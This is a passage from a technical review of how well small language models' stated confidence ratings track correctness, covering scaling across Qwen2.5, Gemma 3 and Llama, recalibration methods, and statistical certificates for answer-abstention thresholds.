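The AUROC, however, rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Some of the AUARC gain may come from breaking ties, since breaking them at random also raises the stepwise area in the two-value example, from 0.78 to about 0.80. Merdjanovska and colleagues don't report a comparison with random tie-breaking. The new scores give a developer many more thresholds to choose from but separate right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than before.

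They also didn't try the method on a small model. If a saturated model gives "95" a probability of 0.999 after every answer, the weighted scores will differ only in the decimals, and those differences may be noise.

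## What changes with model size

Larger models usually answer more questions correctly. Their confidence ratings may also be better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but this is hard to establish because most measures of confidence improve automatically when accuracy does.

### Eleven models and two sets of questions

Of the studies of small models, Shen's covers the widest range of sizes. Its eleven models come from three families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion) and Meta's Llama (Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). Each model answered 1,471 questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 from TruthfulQA, for a total of 25,168 predictions. A single prompt asked for an option letter and a whole-number confidence, separated by a comma. Shen reserved 200 questions from each benchmark for recalibration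 and computed the results on the rest.

Before running the models, Shen discovered a fault in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA: the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always answered A with a confidence of 95 would have had perfect accuracy and an ECE of 0.05, which looks excellent. Shen shuffled the options, after which A was correct in 203 questions, B in 223, C in 200 and D in 191. The same model would now be right 24.8% of the time and have an ECE of 0.70. The fault could affect any study that uses this version without shuffling, and it would most improve the apparent results of models that favor the first option.

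### Accuracy rises toward a fixed number

These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge:

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.834 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.979 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.922 | 0.579 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.941 | 0.655 |

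The largest model's ECE is less than a twentieth of the smallest model's, but the larger models don't give lower confidence ratings. Median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets of questions. Shen concludes that calibration improves because accuracy rises toward this nearly fixed level.

The fourth column, which isn't in Shen's paper, supports this. It shows accuracy plus ECE, which is the highest mean confidence possible given the lower limit on ECE. This sum equals the mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. On that assumption, mean confidence rose by about 11 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, which alone would have made calibration worse, but accuracy rose by 58 points, so calibration improved. The 3-billion-parameter model was probably much more confident than the 1.5-billion one, which would explain why ECE went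 up slightly between them even though accuracy improved.

The pattern is even clearer in Gemma 3, whose accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 25.5% to 72.6% and then 89.2%, while accuracy plus ECE stayed between 0.94 and 0.96.

A low ECE that arises this way doesn't carry over to harder questions. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B had an accuracy of 78.5% and an ECE of 0.129, more than five times its ECE on ARC-Challenge. Gemma 3 12B's ECE rose from 0.068 on ARC-Challenge to 0.262 on TruthfulQA.

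Yang and colleagues also found that older models of all sizes, from 2 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, were overconfident, and that most of the improvement in calibration came from higher accuracy. In some families, confidence fell beyond a certain size, but even the models with at least 70 billion parameters had an ECE of around 0.1.

### Discrimination doesn't follow size as closely

In the Qwen2.5 series, AUROC on ARC-Challenge rises with each increase in model size from 1.5 billion parameters upward. The small dip before that could easily be due to chance. In the Llama models, AUROC hardly changes with size, going from 0.531 to 0.533 to 0.538.

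Gemma 3 12B doesn't fit a simple pattern of ratings improving with model size. It answered 89.2% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, lower than the 4-billion version's 0.544. Its roughly 137 errors were enough to keep the margin of error to about ±0.05, so its ratings on this set were much less informative than those of Qwen2.5 14B. On TruthfulQA, however, its AUROC of 0.640 was the highest of all eleven models. Its ratings can therefore be informative, but a good result on one set of questions doesn't guarantee one on another.

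The trend in AUROC may also depend on the prompt. Shen reworded the prompt and reran three of the models on TruthfulQA. With the original wording, AUROC was 0.489 for Gemma 3 1B, 0.519 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.629 for Qwen2.5 14B. With the new wording, all three were between 0.54 and 0.58, so the gap between the smallest and largest model shrank from 0.14 to at most 0.04.

### Lucky guesses limit the AUROC of weak models

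On multiple-choice questions, a weak model gets many of its right answers by luck, and no confidence rating can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Suppose a model has learned the answers to some questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. To match Qwen2.5 0.5B's accuracy of 33.7%, it would need to have learned 11.6% of the answers and guess another 22.1% correctly. Even if it gave every learned answer a high rating and every guess a low one, 66% of its right answers would get the same low rating as its wrong ones, and its AUROC would be only 0.67.

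By the same calculation, the AUROC limit is 0.5 for a model with 25% accuracy, 0.92 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.98 for Gemma 3 12B. These limits are rough, because real models also have partial knowledge and firm misconceptions, but they change how to read the AUROCs near 0.5 in Shen's results. Gemma 3 1B answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly on both sets, so its ratings could hardly have separated right answers from wrong ones. The problem with its ratings was that they were above 90 when they should have been about 25. Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 3 12B could have had much higher AUROCs on ARC-Challenge than they did.

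### How better answers improve the scores of unchanged ratings

AUROC can rise with accuracy even when guessing plays no part. For example, two hypothetical models could answer the same 100 easy and 100 hard questions, both giving a rating of 95 to every easy question and 90 to every hard one.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to easy questions | 60 | 95 |
| Right answers to hard questions | 30 | 60 |
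| Accuracy | 45% | 77.5% |
| ECE | 0.475 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The two models gave identical ratings on all 200 questions, although the larger model appears better calibrated and better at detecting its mistakes. Its AUROC is higher because nearly all its errors are on the hard questions, which have the lower rating. Within either the easy or the hard questions, both models have an AUROC of 0.5.

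Most comparisons confound model size with accuracy and question difficulty. A larger model gets more questions right, and the ones it still gets wrong are different and usually harder. An experimenter can reduce this problem by giving the larger model harder questions until both models have the same accuracy, or by comparing the models within groups of equally difficult questions, with difficulty measured by how often other models answer correctly. If the larger model's advantage remains, its ratings are more informative about its individual answers; otherwise, it was only better at answering.

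### Models of different sizes with similar accuracy

No one seems to have designed such an experiment for small models, but some of Shen's models happen to have similar accuracy on the same questions.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 |
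| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

The largest model has the best AUROC in two of the four groups and the best ECE in only one. Size gives no consistent advantage here once accuracy is about equal. Every group mixes model families, though, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

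Comparing models within one family avoids this, but models of different sizes then reach similar accuracy only on different question sets. Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA was about as accurate as Qwen2.5 3B on ARC-Challenge (78.5% against 75.0%) and had a higher AUROC (0.629 against 0.554). The 7B model on TruthfulQA also had a higher AUROC than the 1.5B model on ARC-Challenge (0.581 against 0.492). The confidence ratings of larger Qwen2.5 models may therefore separate right answers from wrong ones better, unless mistakes on TruthfulQA are easier to detect.

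On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, Karmakar and Chatterjee also found no advantage for larger models. Three of their models answered 23% to 28% of the questions correctly. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had the lowest ECE for its stated confidence, at 0.625, compared with 0.673 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.707 for Mistral 7B.

Models of nearly equal size can also differ widely in how informative their confidence is. Cacioli tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Confidence carried almost twice as much information about correctness in the best model as in the worst. Gemma 2 9B, the largest, had the least informative confidence on both sets. The more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence on TriviaQA (rank correlation −0.80), but not on Natural Questions. With only four models, a correlation at least this strong in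 either direction would arise by chance a third of the time.

### Failing the format and lacking a signal

Very small models may also fail to give their ratings in the requested format. Llama 3.2 1B followed Shen's format in only 27.7% of its replies. A more lenient parser, which accepted other formats when the meaning was clear, extracted a usable rating from 71.6%. The other ten models followed the format in more than 96% of replies and gave a usable rating in more than 99%.

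Failure to follow the rating format is a separate problem from uninformative ratings. Gemma 3 1B followed the format almost perfectly, yet its AUROC was 0.516 on ARC-Challenge and 0.489 on TruthfulQA, no better than Llama 3.2 1B's 0.531 and 0.503. A better parser or restricted decoding can recover ratings from a model like Llama 3.2 1B but can't make them informative.

Larger models can fail the format too. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) tested a prompt for a rating from 0 to 100 and kept only the replies that included the label "Probability:". Llama 3 8B often left the label out, so only 25.9% of its replies were kept, compared with at least 99.1% for every other model. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested ten models of 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and found only weak correlations between a model's size and how much its accuracy varied with the prompt. Some correlations were positive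 and one was negative, but none was statistically significant.

### Evidence from larger models

Models above 14 billion parameters show clearer signs of graded confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. With ten verbal categories, it had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, and it used both ends of the scale, though it favored the top. With a scale from 0 to 9, the ECE was 0.17 and the AUROC 0.68. In Cacioli's TriviaQA test, Gemma 3 4B gave nearly constant ratings, with an AUROC of only 0.55.

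The larger size may not explain the difference, because the prompts also differed, and even Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.65 with the category prompt. Running one prompt on all the Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, would show how much of the difference is due to size.

Results from other studies differ on the trend. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) reports that the AUROC of stated confidence is noticeably lower in small models and generally improves from Qwen3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Those two models have different makers, so size isn't the only difference between them. Xia and colleagues found that confidence became slightly more stable under rewording as models grew, but not consistently across models and methods. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, accuracy generally rose with size, but ECE and AUROC did not generally improve.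 Its size comparison measured confidence by repeated sampling, so it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

Even among the most capable models, accuracy and calibration don't always go together. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 such models, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

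### Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4

Most of the small models in these comparisons date from 2024 or early 2025. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested newer models in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, but didn't ask for a numeric rating. They showed each model its own answer, asked whether it was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and used the probability of "Yes" as the confidence. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUROC. MedMCQA consists of medical entrance exam questions.

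| | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 36%, 0.57 | 35%, 0.67 | 20%, 0.65 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48%, 0.71 | 38%, 0.67 | 19%, 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 61%, 0.73 | 48%, 0.66 | 31%, 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60%, 0.51 | 60%, 0.51 | 40%, 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65%, 0.71 | 56%, 0.62 | 42%, 0.64 |

Qwen3.5 9B had a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on all three sets, although GPT-4.1 was more accurate. The near-chance results for GPT-OSS are probably due to the method, because the log-probabilities of its sampled answers had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74. These results show that small models can produce informative confidence signals, but not that they can express those signals as numeric ratings.

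Checking and revising an answer is harder still. In *SIEVE* (2026), Kim asked six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters to check their own answers to GSM8K problems. None became more accurate, and Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points. The losses were statistically clear only among the smaller models, but Kim argues that the reliability of such checks isn't a simple function of size.

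Results for stated numbers are available for Qwen3. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, gave three sizes of the model seven sets of mathematics problems. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1. These are the results before Fan and colleagues trained the models further:

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
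|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 26.8% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| ECE | 0.531 | 0.468 | 0.474 |
| AUROC of the written number | 0.691 | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| AUROC with digits weighted by probability | 0.717 | 0.765 | 0.772 |

Accuracy rose by 17 points from the smallest model to the largest, but ECE fell by only 0.06. Accuracy plus ECE went from 0.80 to 0.91, so the larger models were probably more confident as well as more accurate. The AUROC of the written number fell, but this may not hold for other problems, since three of the seven problem sets have only 30 problems each.

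The trend reverses in the last row, where Fan and colleagues weighted each possible digit by its probability, much as Merdjanovska and colleagues did with Qwen3 32B. This raised the AUROC by 0.03 in the smallest model and by 0.13 in the largest. Part of the gain comes from removing the randomness of sampling, since the models wrote their numbers at a temperature of 0.7. The 8-billion model's written numbers separate its right answers from its wrong ones less well than the 1.7-billion model's do, but its probability-weighted numbers separate them better.

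## What recalibration can and cannot repair

A developer who knows that a model's ratings are too high can correct them by recalibration, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The developer usually collects ratings on a calibration set, often a few hundred questions with known answers, and fits a function $g$ that turns each rating $c$ into an estimate of how often answers with that rating are right. The developer then uses $g(c)$ instead of $c$.

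If a model always rates its confidence at 95 out of 100 and gets 60% of its answers right, the best recalibration function sets $g(0.95)=0.60$. This lowers the ECE from 0.35 to 0, but the rating is still constant, so the AUROC stays at 0.5 whichever recalibration method the developer uses.

### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Two of the three standard methods use the logit of the rating $c$, $\mathrm{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit back into a probability.

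Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant $T$:

$$g(c)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls ratings toward 50%. This temperature is separate from the one that controls sampling. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that adjusting $T$ alone was often sufficient to calibrate image and document classifiers. They applied it to the network's internal scores. Shen instead applied it to the written ratings, using the $T$ between 0.1 and 100 that gave the lowest ECE on the calibration set.

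Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, has a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, and the developer fits both by logistic regression:

$$g(c)=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\big)$$

With $b=0$ and $a=1/T$ it is the same as temperature scaling. The offset lets it lower all the ratings at once, as in the last column:

| Rating | Temperature, $T=2$ | Temperature, $T=10$ | Platt, $a=0.5$, $b=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
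| 60 | 55% | 51% | 31% |
| 80 | 67% | 53% | 42% |
| 95 | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 99 | 91% | 61% | 79% |

Neither formula works for a rating of 100, because its logit is infinite. The program has to replace 100 with a slightly lower number, and the choice of number can matter a lot for small models because they often write 100.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It looks for the function that minimizes $\sum_i (g(c_i)-y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, on the sole condition that $g$ never decreases. In practice, the method starts with the accuracy at each rating and merges neighboring ratings whenever the higher one has the lower accuracy. Suppose the calibration set has these 100 answers:

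| Rating | Answers | Right | Accuracy | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 90 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 63% |
| 95 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 63% |
| 100 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% |

Answers rated 95 were right less often than those rated 90, so isotonic regression assigns both groups their joint accuracy of 44/70. If the dip was a fluke of these 100 answers, merging the groups has removed a real difference between them. *On the Calibration of Nested Dichotomies for Large Multiclass Tasks* (2018) warns that isotonic regression can overfit small samples because its shape is so flexible.

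### Why the ranking survives

Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, which means that a higher rating always gets a higher output. Platt scaling is too, provided that $a$ is positive. Shen's proof that such a function can't change the AUROC or the trade-off between coverage and risk takes a few steps:

1. If $c_i>c_j$, then $g(c_i)>g(c_j)$. If $c_i=c_j$, then $g(c_i)=g(c_j)$.
2. The AUROC depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence and on which pairs are tied. Neither has changed, so the AUROC hasn't either.
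3. Take any threshold $\tau$ on the old scale. An answer has $c_i\ge\tau$ exactly when $g(c_i)\ge g(\tau)$, so the threshold $g(\tau)$ on the new scale accepts the same answers.
4. Conversely, take any threshold on the new scale that accepts at least one answer, and let $c^*$ be the lowest original rating among the accepted answers. The threshold $c^*$ on the old scale accepts the same answers.
5. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the threshold accepts, so every combination available before is available afterwards, and no new ones appear.

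In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B by reinforcement learning to answer correctly. They wanted 75% accuracy on the medical exam questions whose confidence ratings met a chosen threshold. The model was right only 66.6% of the time at its highest rating, 100, so no threshold could reach the target. Temperature scaling, with a fitted $T$ of 47.9, compressed the ratings into the range from 50% to 62% but left accuracy at the top rating at 66.6%. A rating of 99 would become 52%, while a rating of 100 becomes 62%. This gap comes almost entirely from the finite number that the program substitutes for the infinite logit of 100%.

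*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) cites a 2023 finding that temperature scaling can help a classifier decide which answers to keep. This is possible because a classifier can have a score for every option, and scaling all of them can change how its answers rank by confidence. Suppose the options on one question have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and on another 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. With $T=2$, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second answer overtakes the first. Scaling cannot reorder answers this way when each has only a single written confidence rating.

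Isotonic regression can change the AUROC because it turns merged ratings into ties. In the table of 100 answers, the AUROC rises from 0.55 to 0.57, but those same answers determined which ratings to merge, so it could just as well fall on new questions.

### The floor under temperature scaling

If every rating is above 50%, every logit is positive. Dividing a positive number by $T$ leaves it positive, so every recalibrated rating is still above 50%, however large $T$ is. Since the ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, a model with an accuracy below one half must have

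$$\mathrm{ECE}\;\ge\;\bar g-\mathrm{acc}\;>\;\tfrac12-\mathrm{acc},$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean recalibrated rating. Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, so its ECE can't go below 0.276. Shen's search for the best $T$ ran into its upper limit of 100, and the ECE was 0.283. The remaining 0.007 is about what one would expect, because at $T=100$ a rating of 95 becomes 50.7%.

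Eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and question set hit that limit. Shen writes that all eight came within one percentage point of the bound, but the published figures support this for only five. Gemma 3 1B was 1.7 points from the bound on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on TruthfulQA, and Qwen2.5 1.5B was 3.0 points from it on TruthfulQA. The way the program handles ratings of 100 could explain Gemma's gaps. If it lowers them to 99.9%, scaling with $T=100$ turns them into 51.7%. This wouldn't explain Qwen's 3.0-point gap. The bound holds in all eight cases.

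Platt scaling can go below the floor because it has an offset, $b$. With $a$ close to 0 and $b=-1.24$, it maps every rating to about 22.4%, the value needed to calibrate Qwen2.5 0.5B on TruthfulQA.

### What the methods achieved

The averages below come from Shen's results on the test questions, after fitting each function on 200 others.

| Average ECE | Raw ratings | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
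|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight combinations at the limit of $T$ | 0.552 | 0.209 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| The other 14 | 0.224 | 0.072 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| All 22 | 0.343 | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.051 |

Platt scaling cut the average error by more than four fifths. Its lead over temperature scaling comes mainly from the eight combinations where temperature scaling was bound to fail. In five of the other 14, temperature scaling did slightly better. Qwen2.5 14B was already so well calibrated on ARC-Challenge that Platt scaling raised its error from 0.023 to 0.033 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.028, contrary to Shen's claim that both methods improved every combination.

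These low errors are easier to reach than they look. Qwen2.5 0.5B had an ECE of 0.022 on ARC-Challenge after Platt scaling, although its AUROC was only 0.522. Rating every answer at the model's accuracy on the 200 calibration questions would do about as well, since accuracy measured on that many questions is typically off by about 3 points. For a model like this, recalibration replaces an unjustified "95%" with a realistic "about a third". The user learns how often the model is right, but not which answers to check.

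Isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct ratings from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and to one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept them all. Shen prefers Platt scaling for this reason, because fewer ratings leave fewer thresholds. But a separate level is useful only if its accuracy really differs from its neighbor's. If isotonic regression merges all the ratings into one, accuracy showed no upward trend across the ratings on the calibration set, and the 20 levels that Platt scaling preserves may be noise. All 22 of Shen's Platt slopes were positive, yet AUROC on the test questions was below 0.5 in five combinations.

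When the ratings help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, recalibration converts them into estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct. For Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, Platt scaling turned a rating of 100 into 94% and a rating of 90 into 69.6%. In Shen's example, a legal answer rated 90 was wrong, and a person who sees 69.6% beside it has more reason to check it than one who sees 90%.

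The correction has to fit the task as well as the model. The best $T$ for Qwen2.5 7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, and for Gemma 3 4B it was 3.24 and 57.8. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set that stayed below the limit, one shared temperature gave an average ECE of 0.157, one per question set gave 0.155, and one per combination gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error, but the comparison doesn't include one temperature per model. The large differences between tasks suggest that a single temperature for each model might not do well.

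### A certificate for a threshold

A developer may want a guarantee more than accurate ratings, such as "at most 20% of the answers the model keeps will be wrong". Choosing a threshold that meets the target on a calibration set doesn't guarantee that it will do so on new questions. In the study by Luo and colleagues, another version of Qwen2.5 7B, trained to give calibrated ratings, was 81.0% accurate above the threshold on the calibration set. The percentages imply 17 correct answers out of 21. On the test questions, it got 13 of 18 right, or 72.2%, below the target of 75%. Four errors in 21 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 38%.

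The Clopper-Pearson bound is the source of that 38%. Suppose a threshold accepts $n$ answers from the calibration set and $k$ of them are wrong. The bound is the error rate $p$ at which seeing $k$ errors or fewer would have only a small probability $\gamma$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{\,j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\gamma$$

If the true error rate were higher than $p$, so few errors would be even less likely. The bound is therefore too low with probability at most $\gamma$. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) used this bound in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* to guarantee error rates for image classifiers, which had far more labeled examples than Shen's 200 questions.

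A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the best one is more likely to pick one that looks good by chance. The standard remedy is to divide the total error allowance $\delta$ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, each gets $\gamma=0.0025$. The chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is too low is then at most $20\times0.0025=0.05$. The developer can therefore pick any threshold whose bound is within the risk budget, usually the lowest such threshold because it keeps the most answers.

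The best possible result is no errors at all. The sum then has a single term, $(1-p)^n$, and a threshold passes if $(1-r)^n\le0.0025$, where $r$ is the highest acceptable risk:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.8}=26.9\ \text{ for } r=20\%,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.0025}{\ln 0.9}=56.9\ \text{ for } r=10\%$$

A threshold that accepts only correct calibration answers must accept at least 27 of them to meet the 20% error limit and 57 to meet the 10% limit. A threshold that accepts all 200 can include at most 24 errors for the 20% limit and 8 for the 10% limit. These are observed error rates of 12% and 4%, well below the limits.

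Other ways to guard against luck need fewer answers. One is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and certify it on another, as in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). Only one threshold then needs a bound, so it can use the full allowance of 0.05, and the requirement falls to 14 errorless answers for 20% and 29 for 10%. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, instead tests thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full allowance because a bad threshold can be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

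Small implementation details can void the guarantee. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove it for a list of thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration outcomes, with the allowance divided among the thresholds. But their printed algorithm tries every score in the calibration set at the full allowance, which the proof doesn't cover. Shen divides the allowance but takes the candidate thresholds from the ratings in the calibration set, arguing that these ratings are known before anyone marks the answers. Fixing the candidates in advance, for example at every multiple of five, avoids the issue. Isotonic regression is unsuitable here because it uses the marks to decide which ratings to merge.

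### Three certificates out of 22

With a budget of 20%, Shen's procedure certified three of the 22 combinations. With a budget of 10%, it certified none.

| Certified combination | Answers kept | Errors among them | Errors if the model answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

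The ratings contributed almost nothing to the first certificate. The model declined to answer only two or three of 1,271 questions, and it would have met the budget if it had answered them all. A constant rating could have met the requirements for the same certificate more easily. With only one candidate threshold, the allowance would not need to be divided, so the limit for 200 calibration answers would be 30 errors instead of 24.

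In the second case the ratings helped a little. About 30% of the answers the model handed over were wrong, compared with 10.8% of those it kept. The model needed its ratings to stay within the budget only on TruthfulQA, where it had to hand over more than half the questions.

Kotte gives a formula for how few it could have handed over. If a model's error rate is $\mu$ and the budget is $r<\mu$, the best it can do is to pass on only wrong answers. Passing on a share $d$ of all questions leaves an error rate of $(\mu-d)/(1-d)$, which is within the budget only if

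$$d\ge\frac{\mu-r}{1-r}.$$

For Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA, this is $(0.215-0.20)/0.80$, or about 2%, but the model passed on 56%. Most of the difference arises because the ratings separate right from wrong answers only modestly (AUROC 0.629), and some arises because the bound is conservative.

The empty result at 10% has a different cause in at least one case. Qwen2.5 14B's error rate of 8.2% on ARC-Challenge was already below the budget, but that rate produces about 16 errors in 200 answers, twice the number allowed with 20 candidates. The model would need roughly 2,200 calibration questions to have an even chance of a certificate for all its answers. Chance can also decide whether a model near the limit gets a certificate. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on the ARC-Challenge test questions (89.2% against 87.9%) but didn't get a certificate at 20%. At 89.2% accuracy,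 a sample of 200 has about 22 errors on average, and a few more would be enough to fail.

### Carrying a threshold to another task

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set. Shen tested what happens when they don't by choosing uncertified thresholds on ARC-Challenge for a 20% budget and applying them to TruthfulQA. In the last two columns, each question set had its own temperature, so the recalibration was right for TruthfulQA and only the threshold came from ARC-Challenge.

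| | Kept, raw ratings | Errors | Kept, after temperature scaling | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0% | none kept |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

With raw ratings, all five models exceeded the error budget. Four of them kept nearly every answer, so their error rates were close to what they would have been without a threshold. The models gave high ratings on both sets, and a threshold lenient enough for the easier questions rejected almost no answers to the harder ones. Temperature scaling brought only Gemma 3 12B close to meeting the budget. Its ratings were the most informative of the five on TruthfulQA, with an AUROC of 0.640. Correcting the scale made no difference for Llama 3.1 8B, which had an AUROC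 of 0.519.

Kotte found the same problem with token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers as confidence measures. Thresholds moved from one dataset to another exceeded a 10% error budget in 14 of 16 cases, and adjusting the threshold as errors came in didn't reduce that number. The new datasets were hard, with error rates of 40% to 84%, so even with a perfect confidence measure, the model would have had to decline at least a third of the questions to stay within the budget. A monitor that was later given the correct answer to every question, including those the model had declined, stayed within the budget in all 16 cases by withholding answers whenever it lacked evidence. Few deployments can supply those answers, because people let a model work alone to avoid checking everything.

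## Information inside the model that the number leaves out

When several answers have the same confidence rating, a developer needs other information to find the wrong ones. If the model runs locally, the developer can use several signals from inside the model. In most direct comparisons on small models, these signals separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does.

### Five alternatives and their costs

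The simplest alternative is the mean token log-probability. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$, it is

$$\bar\ell=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Dividing by $T$ keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean log-probability is −0.34. Some researchers average the probabilities themselves, which gives 0.73.

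First-token entropy uses only the start of the answer but takes all the possible first tokens $v$ into account:

$$H_1=-\sum_v p(v\mid x)\log_2 p(v\mid x).$$

Suppose two answers both begin with a token of probability 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit if one other token has the remaining 0.5, but 3.8 bits if fifty others share it equally. Higher entropy means more doubt, so experimenters reverse its sign before computing an AUROC.

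In a self-check, the experimenter asks the model a yes/no question about the answer, or about whether the model can answer at all. The experimenter then ignores the printed word and computes $P(\text{yes})/(P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no}))$ from the probabilities of the two tokens.

Agreement among samples, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, needs only text.

An activation classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate whether an answer is right. For each token, every layer computes a list $h$ of activations, typically several thousand numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and an offset $b$, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is right, $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$. The developer fits the weights $w$ and the offset by logistic regression on answers already marked right or wrong.

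| Signal | Access needed | Marked answers needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | probabilities of the written tokens | no | almost none |
| First-token entropy | probabilities of all possible first tokens | no | almost none |
| Yes/no self-check | probabilities of two tokens | no | one short call |
| Agreement among samples | text only | no | several more answers |
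| Activation classifier | activations | yes | almost none after training |

The third column concerns ranking the answers. Choosing a threshold for any of the five measures requires some answers already marked right or wrong, because a mean log-probability of −0.34, for example, doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

### Stated confidence against other signals in Gemma 3 4B

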